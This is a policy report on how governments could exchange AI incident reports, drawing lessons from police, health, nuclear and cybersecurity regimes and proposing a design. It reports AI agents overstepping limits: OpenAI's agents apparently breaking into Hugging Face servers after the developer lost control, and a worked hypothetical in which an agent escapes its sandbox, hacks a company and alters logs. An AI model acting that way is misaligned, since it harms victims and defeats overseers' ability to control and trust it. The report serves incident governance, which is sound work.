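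### How do other treaties deal with rare events?

Police officers get practice from handling many similar cases. Serious AI incidents are rare, and each may be unlike the last. An exchange could also share near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, including near misses would give officials far more reports to learn from, though many would still be unlike any they had read before.

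#### The International Health Regulations

New diseases create the same difficulty, and the International Health Regulations handle it better than police law would. They don't rely only on a list of known diseases. A country has to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that at least two of these things are true:

- The event has a serious effect on public health.
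- It is unusual or unexpected.
- It could spread to other countries.
- It could lead to restrictions on international travel or trade.

A similar test would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which was unexpected and could have reached servers in any country. California's narrower definitions didn't cover it.

The Regulations have worked less well when a country has reasons to keep quiet. The WHO learned of the first known cluster of Covid-19 cases from a notice that Wuhan's health authority published on 31 December 2019. It asked China for details the next day, and China replied on 3 January, although the rules allow 24 hours for a first reply. Openness can also harm a country. After South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reports a dangerous AI model, other countries could likewise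 ban it.

#### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify other countries if a radioactive release may affect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs exercises in which governments practise sending and answering these notifications. The exercises give officials experience they would otherwise get only from real accidents, and an AI exchange could run similar exercises cheaply.

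The convention can't force a country to admit a release. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and the evidence pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts were too small to endanger people in most of Europe, so the duty to report may not have applied. Foreign scientists could still measure the cloud, whereas a near miss inside an AI company leaves nothing in the air for another country to detect.

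For less serious events, the IAEA has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join, so somebody has already collected and filtered the reports. The same condition for AI would exclude most of the world. In the published version of their study, Wei and Heim (2026) found that in November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI.

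Even these duties don't cover the same events. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content, which may include a forbidden political statement. If China and the United States exchanged everything their laws require companies to report, much of it would be useless to the country receiving it.

### Findings that a state may want to keep

A police report seldom gives the receiving country an advantage over the sender, but an AI evaluation finding might if it shows how to make a model attack computers. In the nearest police example, states did not enter the names of some foreign fighters in Europol's main database in 2014, but the parallel isn't very close because a list of suspects is not a weapon.

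Cybersecurity is a better comparison. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when attackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England. The agency had kept the flaw secret from its own country's largest software company, so a duty to tell foreign governments probably wouldn't have made it disclose the flaw.

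Cybersecurity response teams in governments and companies nevertheless share a great deal of information every day. They contact one another directly and use four colour labels to show how far a recipient may pass something on. A team can send others the signs of an attack, or a way to block it, without naming the victim. This is faster than most police exchange and doesn't require a treaty.

The networks of cybersecurity response teams have failed in two ways that matter for AI. When the European Commission proposed new cybersecurity rules in 2020, it found that EU states still did not share information with one another systematically, despite several years with an official network. Politics can also cut members off. In 2019 FIRST, the worldwide association of these teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions. An AI exchange that included both the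 United States and China would face the same pressure.

Governments will therefore probably keep some evaluation findings to themselves or share them only with close allies, even if the rules require wider sharing. They could still send everyone else a defence against the attack, as the response teams do. This works only if the defence doesn't reveal the finding, and some dangerous capabilities may have no such defence.

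### Learning from incidents or punishing them

Police exchange information mainly to catch people, while governments would exchange AI incident reports mainly to prevent more failures. Some governments would also want to punish the developer. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both purposes well, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. They cite a survey of healthcare workers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

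They prefer, roughly, that the law require reports of severe harm and that voluntary channels collect near misses and known weaknesses. One study in their review found that after American states required companies to report cybersecurity breaches to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had reached a similar view in a 2024 proposal for the United States by looking at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It recommended compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public. It was more critical of voluntary reporting, because in healthcare this had left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET wanted one set of minimum requirements that each agency could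 adapt, and an independent agency to investigate the most serious incidents, like the one transport already has.

The warning about inconsistent data is well founded. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The US government can't agree on a single form for these reports, and a dozen governments will find it harder to agree on one for AI incidents.

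Both studies concentrate on reporting within the United States, and Wei and Heim did not calculate whether the benefits of AI reporting would exceed its costs. The studies are better evidence than the police record on how to get companies to report, but the police record still offers much more evidence on how to get reports from one government to another.

### Which police lessons carry over?

The table gives a judgement on each of the main lessons. None of these judgements is based on a direct test, because no exchange of AI reports has run long enough to provide one.

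| Lesson from the police | Does it carry over to AI reports? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States share more when it takes little extra work | Yes | Officials resist double entry in any field, as Britain's return to Interpol shows |
| Senders want control over how others use their information | Yes | Cybersecurity teams use similar labels, and companies fear courts at least as much as police fear leaks |
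| Corrections have to reach everyone who received the first version | Yes | Early AI reports are likely to be wrong or incomplete |
| Countries can exchange data without a common court | Partly | Britain does, but it started as an EU member |
| A legal duty gets states to start | Partly | Few countries would face anything like the Commission, and states have been slow or silent under the health and nuclear treaties |
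| Officers learn to trust one another by working on cases | Partly | Serious AI incidents are rare, so exercises would have to provide some of the practice |
| Searching one another's databases finds what matters | Partly | A new kind of failure calls for a warning, because nobody knows to search for it |
| Sensitive data need fixed deletion dates | Only for users' data | A technical description harms nobody's privacy and may become more useful later |
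| The main task is to make governments share what they hold | No | Developers hold most of the facts, and regulators first have to obtain them |
| Handling codes and supervision are enough to get sensitive information shared | Not for findings with military value | The sender may fear what the recipient's own government would do with the finding |

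## What have governments agreed about sharing AI incidents?

Many governments have agreed that they should tell one another about serious AI incidents, but they have settled very little about how to do it. Most of the relevant texts date from the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and none requires a government to send another a report. At least 24 countries and the European Commission have signed at least one of two declarations in favour of sharing. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not original signatories of either declaration, though the US has announced a separate incident channel with China.

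### The two declarations

Norway and Finland launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The 22 leaders who signed at the launch came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders of Britain, France and Japan were not among them.

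The signatories ask governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The Call contains nothing else about exchanging reports, and this phrase could mean either that governments should forward the reports they receive or merely that they should ask companies the same questions. If Brussels and Canberra adopted one form and each kept the answers to itself, both could say they had done what the Call asks. The Call sets no deadline and names no office. Its other, more ambitious requests are for mandatory testing before companies release a model and a possible international institution that would convene states when models reach certain capability thresholds.

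The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 goes into more detail, and companies signed it as well as states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Neither Google nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

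The list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on the day of the signing, names only six states. The Dutch version, from a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

The signatories describe themselves as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but their more detailed wording is weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. So the nine governments haven't yet agreed that they need such a mechanism.

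Governments and companies might share information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The information could pass between governments, between companies, or between a government and a company. The agents' messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would probably have counted as a precursor signal, and some evaluation findings might as well. But whoever holds the information would have to recognise that it was material.

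The firmest promise in this part of the declaration is that governments will offer secure, confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks. These channels could matter more than the language on alerts, because people outside a company seldom witness its near misses. But a whistleblower's report goes to one government, and the declaration doesn't require that government to tell anyone else.

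### Proposals from Singapore and Britain

Singapore has proposed a pilot that would come closer to an exchange of reports. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that on 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested it at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for the Commission and 22 countries. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share about each. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and find out what goes wrong, before considering a wider framework.

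Wong wants incident reports from the governments and businesses that use AI as well as from developers. These users run into serious failures and near misses that may not trigger any current reporting duty. Their reports would give a country without a frontier developer something to offer in return for other countries' reports, which would reduce the imbalance with the United States. But users see what a model did and often can't tell why, and a victim like Hugging Face may not even know which model was involved. An exchange built on users' reports would therefore probably be more useful for detecting that the same failure has occurred in several countries than for explaining it.

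The pilot would be voluntary, and participants would respect one another's security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Without a narrower definition of those sensitivities, participants could cite them to justify almost any refusal to share. After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert-level work among interested countries. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

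AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Singapore and several other countries have also asked frontier developers directly for more transparency and early warning of threats. According to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*, countries made such requests to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting that October, and wanted faster reporting when someone uses AI systems for cyberattacks. If developers warned a dozen governments at once, the first alert would not have to pass through Washington or Brussels. But each government would then have only the company's account, and the company could stop sharing information because it does so voluntarily.

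Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, put forward a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. He hopes to agree it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are "quick to report incidents".
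- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on incidents concerns developers' obligations to governments and the public, so a state could meet it in full without ever sending a report abroad. It also sets no time limit for what counts as "quick". A British cybersecurity bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, which suggests what the government might have in mind, but that bill covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, along with data centres and IT providers.

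Burnham told MPs that the guardrails should be the start of a conversation, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. It could therefore ask other countries for incident reports before its own law requires AI developers to file them.

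### The countries with the developers

The leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, met at Évian in France in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. Their discussions of AI covered incident sharing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's existing project on the risks of advanced AI, although officials had updated its reporting framework in May.

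Under that framework, developers send the OECD reports on how they manage risk. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in February that 25 organisations in nine countries had done so, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The framework already has much of what an incident exchange would need, including a common format, one office that receives the reports, and a count of submissions. The OECD has also begun to publish analysis of the submissions on its site, in *Inside AI risk management*. However, the reports describe companies' safety procedures, so a developer could submit an excellent one even if its agents had just broken into someone's servers. By Digital Watch's summary, Cormann named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical infrastructure to develop now for the safety of frontier AI. The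 Hiroshima process provides some of that transparency but no incident reports.

The United States also announced a dialogue about AI with its main rival, China, in September 2026, along with a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

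A channel between rivals, unlike an exchange between allies, would be most useful in an emergency, for example if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese servers and the Chinese government had to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate. Neither government has much reason to use it for near misses or evaluation findings, because sharing those could reveal a weakness or a weapon. Even in an emergency, one side may refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.

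China is also setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. If it took up incident reporting, there could be two exchanges, each without reports from the other's developers.

### What do governments tell one another about tests?

Governments began cooperating on evaluation findings before they made declarations on incidents, and that cooperation has produced more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The UK government announced that members would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and would also monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". This promise to monitor incidents came two years before the Hugging Face breach. In its mission statement,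 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes itself as a forum for technical expertise. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests that measuring models has become its main task. The Paris signatories expect the network to make test methods and results easier to compare.

Some institutes have tested models together. The UK institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and published reports on both. In February 2025, Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*). The report assessed the safety of language models in ten languages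 (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025).

Joint testing avoids one of the main obstacles to sharing, which is that an institute that finds something dangerous normally has to decide whether to reveal a secret. When two institutes run the test together, both learn the result at once, so neither has to make that decision. Both need access to the model, however, and for an unreleased model that usually depends on the developer.

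In more recent agreements, governments mostly promise to talk. On 12 November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office. It covers sharing best practice in testing between the UK institute and AI Norway, and exchanging knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The ministers committed only to "explore" these ideas, and the statement creates no legal obligations. Unlike the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, it does name the two ministries that will coordinate the work.

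#### What stays secret

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They did not define "sensitive", so each signatory can withhold whatever it considers dangerous or commercially valuable. A country with no testing institute would still gain a lot from the repository, because it could learn how to run the tests even if it never saw the worst results.

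In the United States, CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A presidential order of June 2026 added a separate, voluntary scheme that gives the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. According to Tanner and colleagues, officials use a classified process to decide which models are covered, and it is unclear whether the scheme will be connected to CAISI's testing. A foreign institute might therefore not even learn that a model is covered.

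Companies also withhold findings. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had good reasons, but a government that reads only the published version knows less than the evaluator.

It is hard to tell from public documents how much the closest allies share in private. Britain and the United States exchange intelligence on many subjects, so their AI institutes may well give each other findings that neither would announce. If AI institutes sort their partners by trust, as police liaison networks do, they will share test methods widely but keep findings about particular dangerous capabilities among two or three governments.

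### Which of these channels work?

The police systems that states use have offices to receive requests, a common format, and often deadlines and statistics. The table shows whether six AI arrangements have these features.

| Arrangement | Office that receives reports | Common format | Deadline | Duty to reply | Count of incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None | None | None | None | None |
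| Paris Declaration | None | Signatories see value in common classification | "Timely" | None | None |
| Singapore's pilot | Not yet | Participants would agree on one first | None proposed | None; voluntary | None; the pilot has not started |
| Manchester Compact | None | UK institute is preparing standards | "Quick", for developers | None | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD | Yes, for risk management | None for incidents | None | None; it counts reports on risk management |
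| UK–Norway statement | Two ministries coordinate, but not specifically for reports | None | None | None; ministers agree to keep in regular contact | None |

These arrangements have hardly reached connection, the first of the four stages of uptake. Signing a declaration on AI involves nothing like the evaluation that a state had to pass before it could exchange data through Prüm. Governments can't enter reports, search them or act on them until there is a system to connect to.

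Suppose a Canadian official learned that a developer's AI agents were attacking a hospital in Kenya. Both countries signed the Call for Control, but it doesn't give the official anyone to call. The warning would probably go through the two countries' cybersecurity response teams, which might be good enough for an attack in progress. If the official instead had a report of a near miss at a Canadian company, it would be much less clear which Kenyan office wanted it or whether Canada could lawfully send it.

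### Should governments start with a pilot or a duty?

The best argument for a pilot is that nobody yet knows what a good international report contains. Eurosur's users disagreed for years about whether one boat was one incident or 30. Five countries that exchanged a few dozen AI reports would run into such disagreements within months and could revise the form. A treaty drafted now might make a bad definition hard to change, as California did with a law that didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. A voluntary scheme is also more likely to attract the United States, whose federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements with developers.

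However, a voluntary scheme tends to attract the countries with the least to hide, and enthusiasm for it may fade. The rise in terrorism messages after the Charlie Hebdo attack didn't last. The declarations of autumn 2026 came within four months of the Hugging Face breach, and officials may care less about incident sharing by the time the experts finish their work. Binding rules also don't always take long. States adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, although it has weaknesses.

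If Finland joined Singapore's pilot without the confidentiality agreement that the AI Act requires, it could send public or harmless information but not the confidential part of a developer's report. Even a voluntary pilot would therefore need some binding rules about what recipients may do with a report. Governments could accept those rules first and leave sending reports voluntary for a year or two. The police evidence also supports restrictions on recipients better than obligations on senders.

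Wong seems to want both approaches, one after the other. Two weeks before he proposed the pilot, he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

Prüm also began with seven countries and grew to cover the whole EU, although it was binding from the start. But a small group can't reveal every problem of a large one. Linking every country's database to all the others takes only 21 connections for seven countries but 351 for the EU's 27, which never built many of them. A pilot among a few willing governments could likewise go well, but they might learn little from it about how sharing would work with 50 members, or whether the United States would send its reports.

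## How would a working exchange of AI incident reports be built?

A working exchange would send urgent warnings to every member at once. Fuller reports would stay in national files, which other members could find through a shared index and then ask to read. Each country would run one contact office. A small central secretariat would assign each event a number, follow up on errors and publish how quickly each country replies.

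Nobody has built a working exchange of AI incident reports. The findings in the table come from European police systems, and applying them to AI is an inference in every case.

| Part of the design | Police finding behind it | How strong is the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| One contact office per country | Central offices often didn't know what other units had sent abroad | Moderate; it rests on interviews and a questionnaire |
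| An index that shows only that a report exists | 26 of 27 EU states got authorisation for DNA searches that reveal no names, but follow-up could take months | Strong that states accept such searches, weak that they act on the results |
| A few required fields and a common event number | Some states counted 30 people in a boat as 30 incidents, others as one | Strong; auditors examined the system |
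| Separate deadlines for warnings and reports | In 2017, 15 countries on average missed the 72-hour limit for asylum seekers' fingerprints | Strong that a deadline exposes delays, weak that it prevents them |
| Handling codes | Officers feared that Europol would pass on whatever they sent | Moderate; nobody has measured whether codes increase sharing |
| A body that chases errors | eu-LISA got 3 million quality warnings a month but couldn't see individual alerts or order corrections | Moderate; some warnings were false alarms |
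| Liaison staff | Staff at one French-Italian centre answered about 80% of foreign requests within four hours | Moderate; it is one centre, though interviews elsewhere agree |
| Published counts | States counted Prüm matches but not what police did with them | Strong; no EU-wide figure exists |
| Entry tests | Ireland passed its fingerprint evaluation by 2018 and still has three partners | Strong that passing a test doesn't ensure use |

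The evidence is stronger on what goes wrong than on how to fix it, because police have seldom tried the remedies for long enough to show that they work. The design should therefore avoid some known mistakes but could still fail in other ways.

### The contact office

The European Union's Directive 2023/977 is a good template. Its preamble says a police contact office should include staff from the three bodies that already handle most foreign requests, along with translators and an on-call judge who can authorise the release of data. An AI contact office could similarly include staff from the regulator that receives companies' reports, the institute that tests models and the national cybersecurity team.

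The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a discussion among 36 experts, explains why the mix matters. Regulators can enforce rules but often lack the testing institutes' expertise in the models. The institutes have no enforcement powers, and few formal links connect the two groups. Placing the office inside a regulator would also help meet the terms of the AI Act, which lets the EU exchange confidential information abroad only with regulatory authorities.

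Few countries will receive enough AI reports to need a dedicated night shift, so the cybersecurity team could take urgent calls and wake a specialist. According to the European Parliament, each EU police office publishes a list of its working languages, which must include English. An AI exchange could use English for the required fields and translate the rest only on request.

Liaison staff would be most useful in Washington, because most frontier developers are American. They could phone whoever has the answer, but they should log each call under its event number within a day so that other members can learn from it.

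Before a country connected to the exchange, the secretariat would send that country's office a mock warning at three in the morning and time the reply. The office would then file a mock report and correct it. It would also have to show that its laws let it honour a handling code, since a court or a public records law might otherwise force it to release a partner's report.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on six points that could serve as a questionnaire. Two of them are whether reporting covers near misses and whether officials have published records of specific incidents they have handled since 2024. A country can't meet the second just by passing a law. The secretariat should repeat the questionnaire every year, because an office that passed once may later lose its staff.

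### What goes into a report?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares three existing incident forms and finds that they collect different information. The European Commission asks for the product's database number and software version. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system and how autonomous it was, while CSET asks for technical documents from the developer. Even a simple field can be ambiguous. The Commission asks for an "end date" but doesn't define it, so one company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

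Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that the same reporter can submit several times, as an initial, follow-up or final report. The body that receives the first version gives it a number, which later versions repeat. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Governments could build on this and require eight things:

1. The event number and the version of the report.
2. Whether the event was an incident or a near miss.
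3. The model's identifier, or "unknown".
4. When the event began, when somebody detected it and when the harm stopped.
5. What the system did, in a few plain sentences.
6. Who suffered what harm, and in which countries.
7. Whether the event is still going on, and any known fix.
8. The handling code and a person to call.

The numbering, versions and treatment of uncertainty follow Sidhu and colleagues. The choice of these eight fields is an untested inference.

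If a victim and a developer reported the same event separately, it would at first have two numbers. The secretariat would keep the older number and redirect the other to it. Occurrences with the same cause would count as one event, with a separate tally of how often it happened. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would be one near miss with 20 occurrences.

The model identifier would link a model's working name, public name and later versions. For a model that anyone can download, it could include a hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the hash would match exact copies but not versions that users had altered. An identifier also can't help a victim who doesn't know whose model attacked it, so GovAI's call for more reliable attribution matters too.

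Each field should also come with a definition and some worked examples, because different rules can use the same word to mean different things. At a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys described using an AI model to try to match different AI rules. He found that "transparency" in an ISO standard meant being able to explain a model, while in the EU's law it meant keeping evidence and logs.

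### When should an incident trigger an international response?

Most events should stay at home, or contact offices will stop reading the warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for picking out the ones that matter abroad. In simplified form, an official asks eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
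3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the event share a cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Has it caused severe harm, meaning at least level four on a five-level scale?
6. Do several countries have to work together to contain it?
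7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other countries or developers share?

The official then escalates the event for a coordinated response, sends other countries an alert, or takes no international action. A yes to question 3 means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The model is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think immediate escalation is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen its model's weights but can't see what the thief does with them.

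In a test on ten cases, the procedure led to escalation in five, an alert in two and no action in three. An espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's coding tool led to immediate escalation. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin led to no action, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

Ten cases chosen by the procedure's designers are a weak test, and the designers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The procedure also handles continuous harms badly. If chatbots worsen some users' mental illness every day in every country, the conditions for crossing borders are always met, so the procedure would issue alerts either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level of harm and escalating when harm rises above it, as banks do with fraud, but this requires data that mostly only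 developers have.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have led to immediate escalation, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But on 16 July Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI hadn't noticed. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding who must raise the alarm.

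An exchange could send an urgent warning for every event that officials escalate, file an ordinary report for every alert, and keep the other cases in the index. If investigators later learned that AI had helped with the ricin plot, officials could still find the record.

### Warnings first, details later

A contact office would send an urgent warning within 24 hours of learning about an event, filling in whatever fields it could. It would complete the full report within 15 days. The slides from NIST's workshop warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and separating the warning from the report leaves time for it. Other offices would confirm a warning within 24 hours and answer requests for details within seven days, the ordinary police limit. These numbers come from health, AI and police rules, and nobody knows whether they would suit AI incident reports.

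The secretariat should also record how long the developer took to tell its own government. Otherwise a government might look slow because the developer had waited a month.

Officials would search the index for reports that didn't justify a warning. It would contain each report's event number, model identifier, type of failure and date, plus technical traces such as the internet addresses an attack came from. A search would show only whether a matching report existed and which country held it. That country's office would decide what to send. It should apply the same conditions as it would to a request from one of its own country's agencies, a principle known in Directive 2023/977 as "equivalent access".

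An index would protect AI reports less well than it protects DNA profiles. French police can't guess whose DNA Austria has, but any government could list the important AI models, because there are few of them. With 50 models and ten types of failure, it could search for all 500 combinations in an afternoon and learn which developers have had which problems. Prüm II's method of turning names into coded strings wouldn't prevent this, because a government that can search the index must be able to produce the codes.

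The secretariat could limit the number of searches, log them and require a reason for each. It could also make sensitive reports searchable only by technical traces, which a searcher is unlikely to know without having seen the same attack.

#### Codes, corrections and counts

Each report would have two labels. The first would show who may see it: named offices, all member governments, companies that need to protect themselves, or the public. The second would show whether recipients may use it in court or to impose a fine. By default they could not, but the sender could allow it. Senders of urgent warnings would agree in advance that recipients could pass them to anyone who had to act on them.

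The secretariat would check the eight required fields of every report but would not see the logs. It could return a report with a missing date, or mark it as unreliable until the sender corrected it. It could also publish how long each country took to correct its reports, but it couldn't order a government to answer. If members filed a few hundred reports a year, two or three people could check them all by hand.

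Under Directive 2023/977, the case management software and SIENA should generate the yearly police statistics automatically. An AI exchange should do the same, and publish for each country:

- how many warnings and reports it sent
- how many requests it answered on time, and the median delay
- how often it refused, and on what grounds
- how often a recipient installed a fix or found the same problem at home.

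The last figure is the most useful but the hardest to collect, because receiving countries have to report back. It is also the hardest to inflate, because a government could send hundreds of trivial reports to look cooperative but couldn't easily make other countries say the reports had helped.

### A separate route for evaluation findings

An evaluation finding can be dangerous to describe, so it shouldn't go into the index. The table suggests how governments could divide its contents.

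| Share at once | Release only on request | Keep out of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| That testers found a dangerous capability, and its general type | How they tested for it and how often the model succeeded | Prompts that reliably produce the behaviour |
| How severe it is | The identity of an unreleased model | Working attack code or laboratory instructions |
| A fix, or signs that someone is using the capability | Logs with the dangerous steps removed | Complete logs |

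The severity rating should measure how much the model adds to what people can already do. A model that lets a beginner attack a power grid is more worrying than one that saves an expert a few hours.

This division is an inference, and it has the weakest police evidence of any part of the design. Europol holds sensitive files that other states can find but can't read without the supplier's consent. However, those files describe suspects and don't explain how to build a weapon. Industry practice offers some support. The slides from NIST's workshop show that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, shares information on "capabilities of concern" and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

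Even a short notice could show a hostile government which company to steal from, for example by revealing that a particular unreleased model is very good at biology. The table therefore lists the identity of unreleased models as information to withhold. Once a model is public, its name should go out immediately, because other countries need it to protect themselves and anyone can test the model anyway.

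A country might ask for the test method because it wants to know whether a model it uses has the same capability. Instead of sharing the method, the originator could run the test on that model and send back only the result. The requesting country would get its answer without learning how to bring out the behaviour, though it would have to trust the originator to run the test honestly.

### One case from start to finish

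A developer in country A is testing how well an AI agent can hack. At 02:00 on a Monday the agent escapes from its sandbox and breaks into a car parts supplier in country B. A telephone company in country C uses an earlier version of the same model to test its own network. All three countries belong to the exchange.

| When | Who does what | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The supplier notices the attack and calls B's contact office, which opens an event, enters "unknown" for the model and sends a warning with the attacker's addresses | All contact offices |
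| Monday, 15:00 | A's office asks developers to look for those addresses in their logs; C's office alerts its network operators | Developers in A and operators in C |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | The developer finds a match, stops the test and tells A's office, which adds the model's identifier to the warning | All contact offices; only the software vendor gets the details of the flaw the agent used |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | C's office tells the telephone company to disconnect its agent, then searches the index and finds that A has a near-miss report from March | C learns that the report exists, but not what it contains |
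| The next Monday | A sends C the technical part of the March report, withholds users' data and explains why | C's office, and the telephone company if the handling code allows it |
| Day 15 | A and B complete their full reports under the same event number | Members see both in the index and can request them |
| Day 40 | Investigators discover that the agent had altered some logs, and A issues a correction | Everyone who received the warning or A's report |

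The exchange would depend heavily on the developer in A. OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents until days after the victim disclosed it, so an official warning with the same information might have made no difference. A law requiring developers to check their logs whenever their government passed on such a warning would have helped.

The case could go wrong in other ways. The supplier might never notice the break-in, or the developer might have deleted its logs. A's government might classify the whole event if its army used the model. C's office can contact the telephone company only if it knows who runs the model, and nobody has a complete list of users for a model that anyone can download. If B's warning leaked before the vendor had fixed the flaw, criminals would know there was a flaw to look for.

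The worst failure in this example was that A had known about a similar near miss since March but had only entered it in the index, where C had no reason to look. A should have sent an alert if the near miss revealed a weakness that other countries shared, but an official had to recognise that before anyone had been harmed. Under the procedure by Gomez and colleagues, officials must ask whether other countries share the weakness, but the procedure can't ensure that they answer correctly.

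### The hard choices

#### Central store or linked national files?

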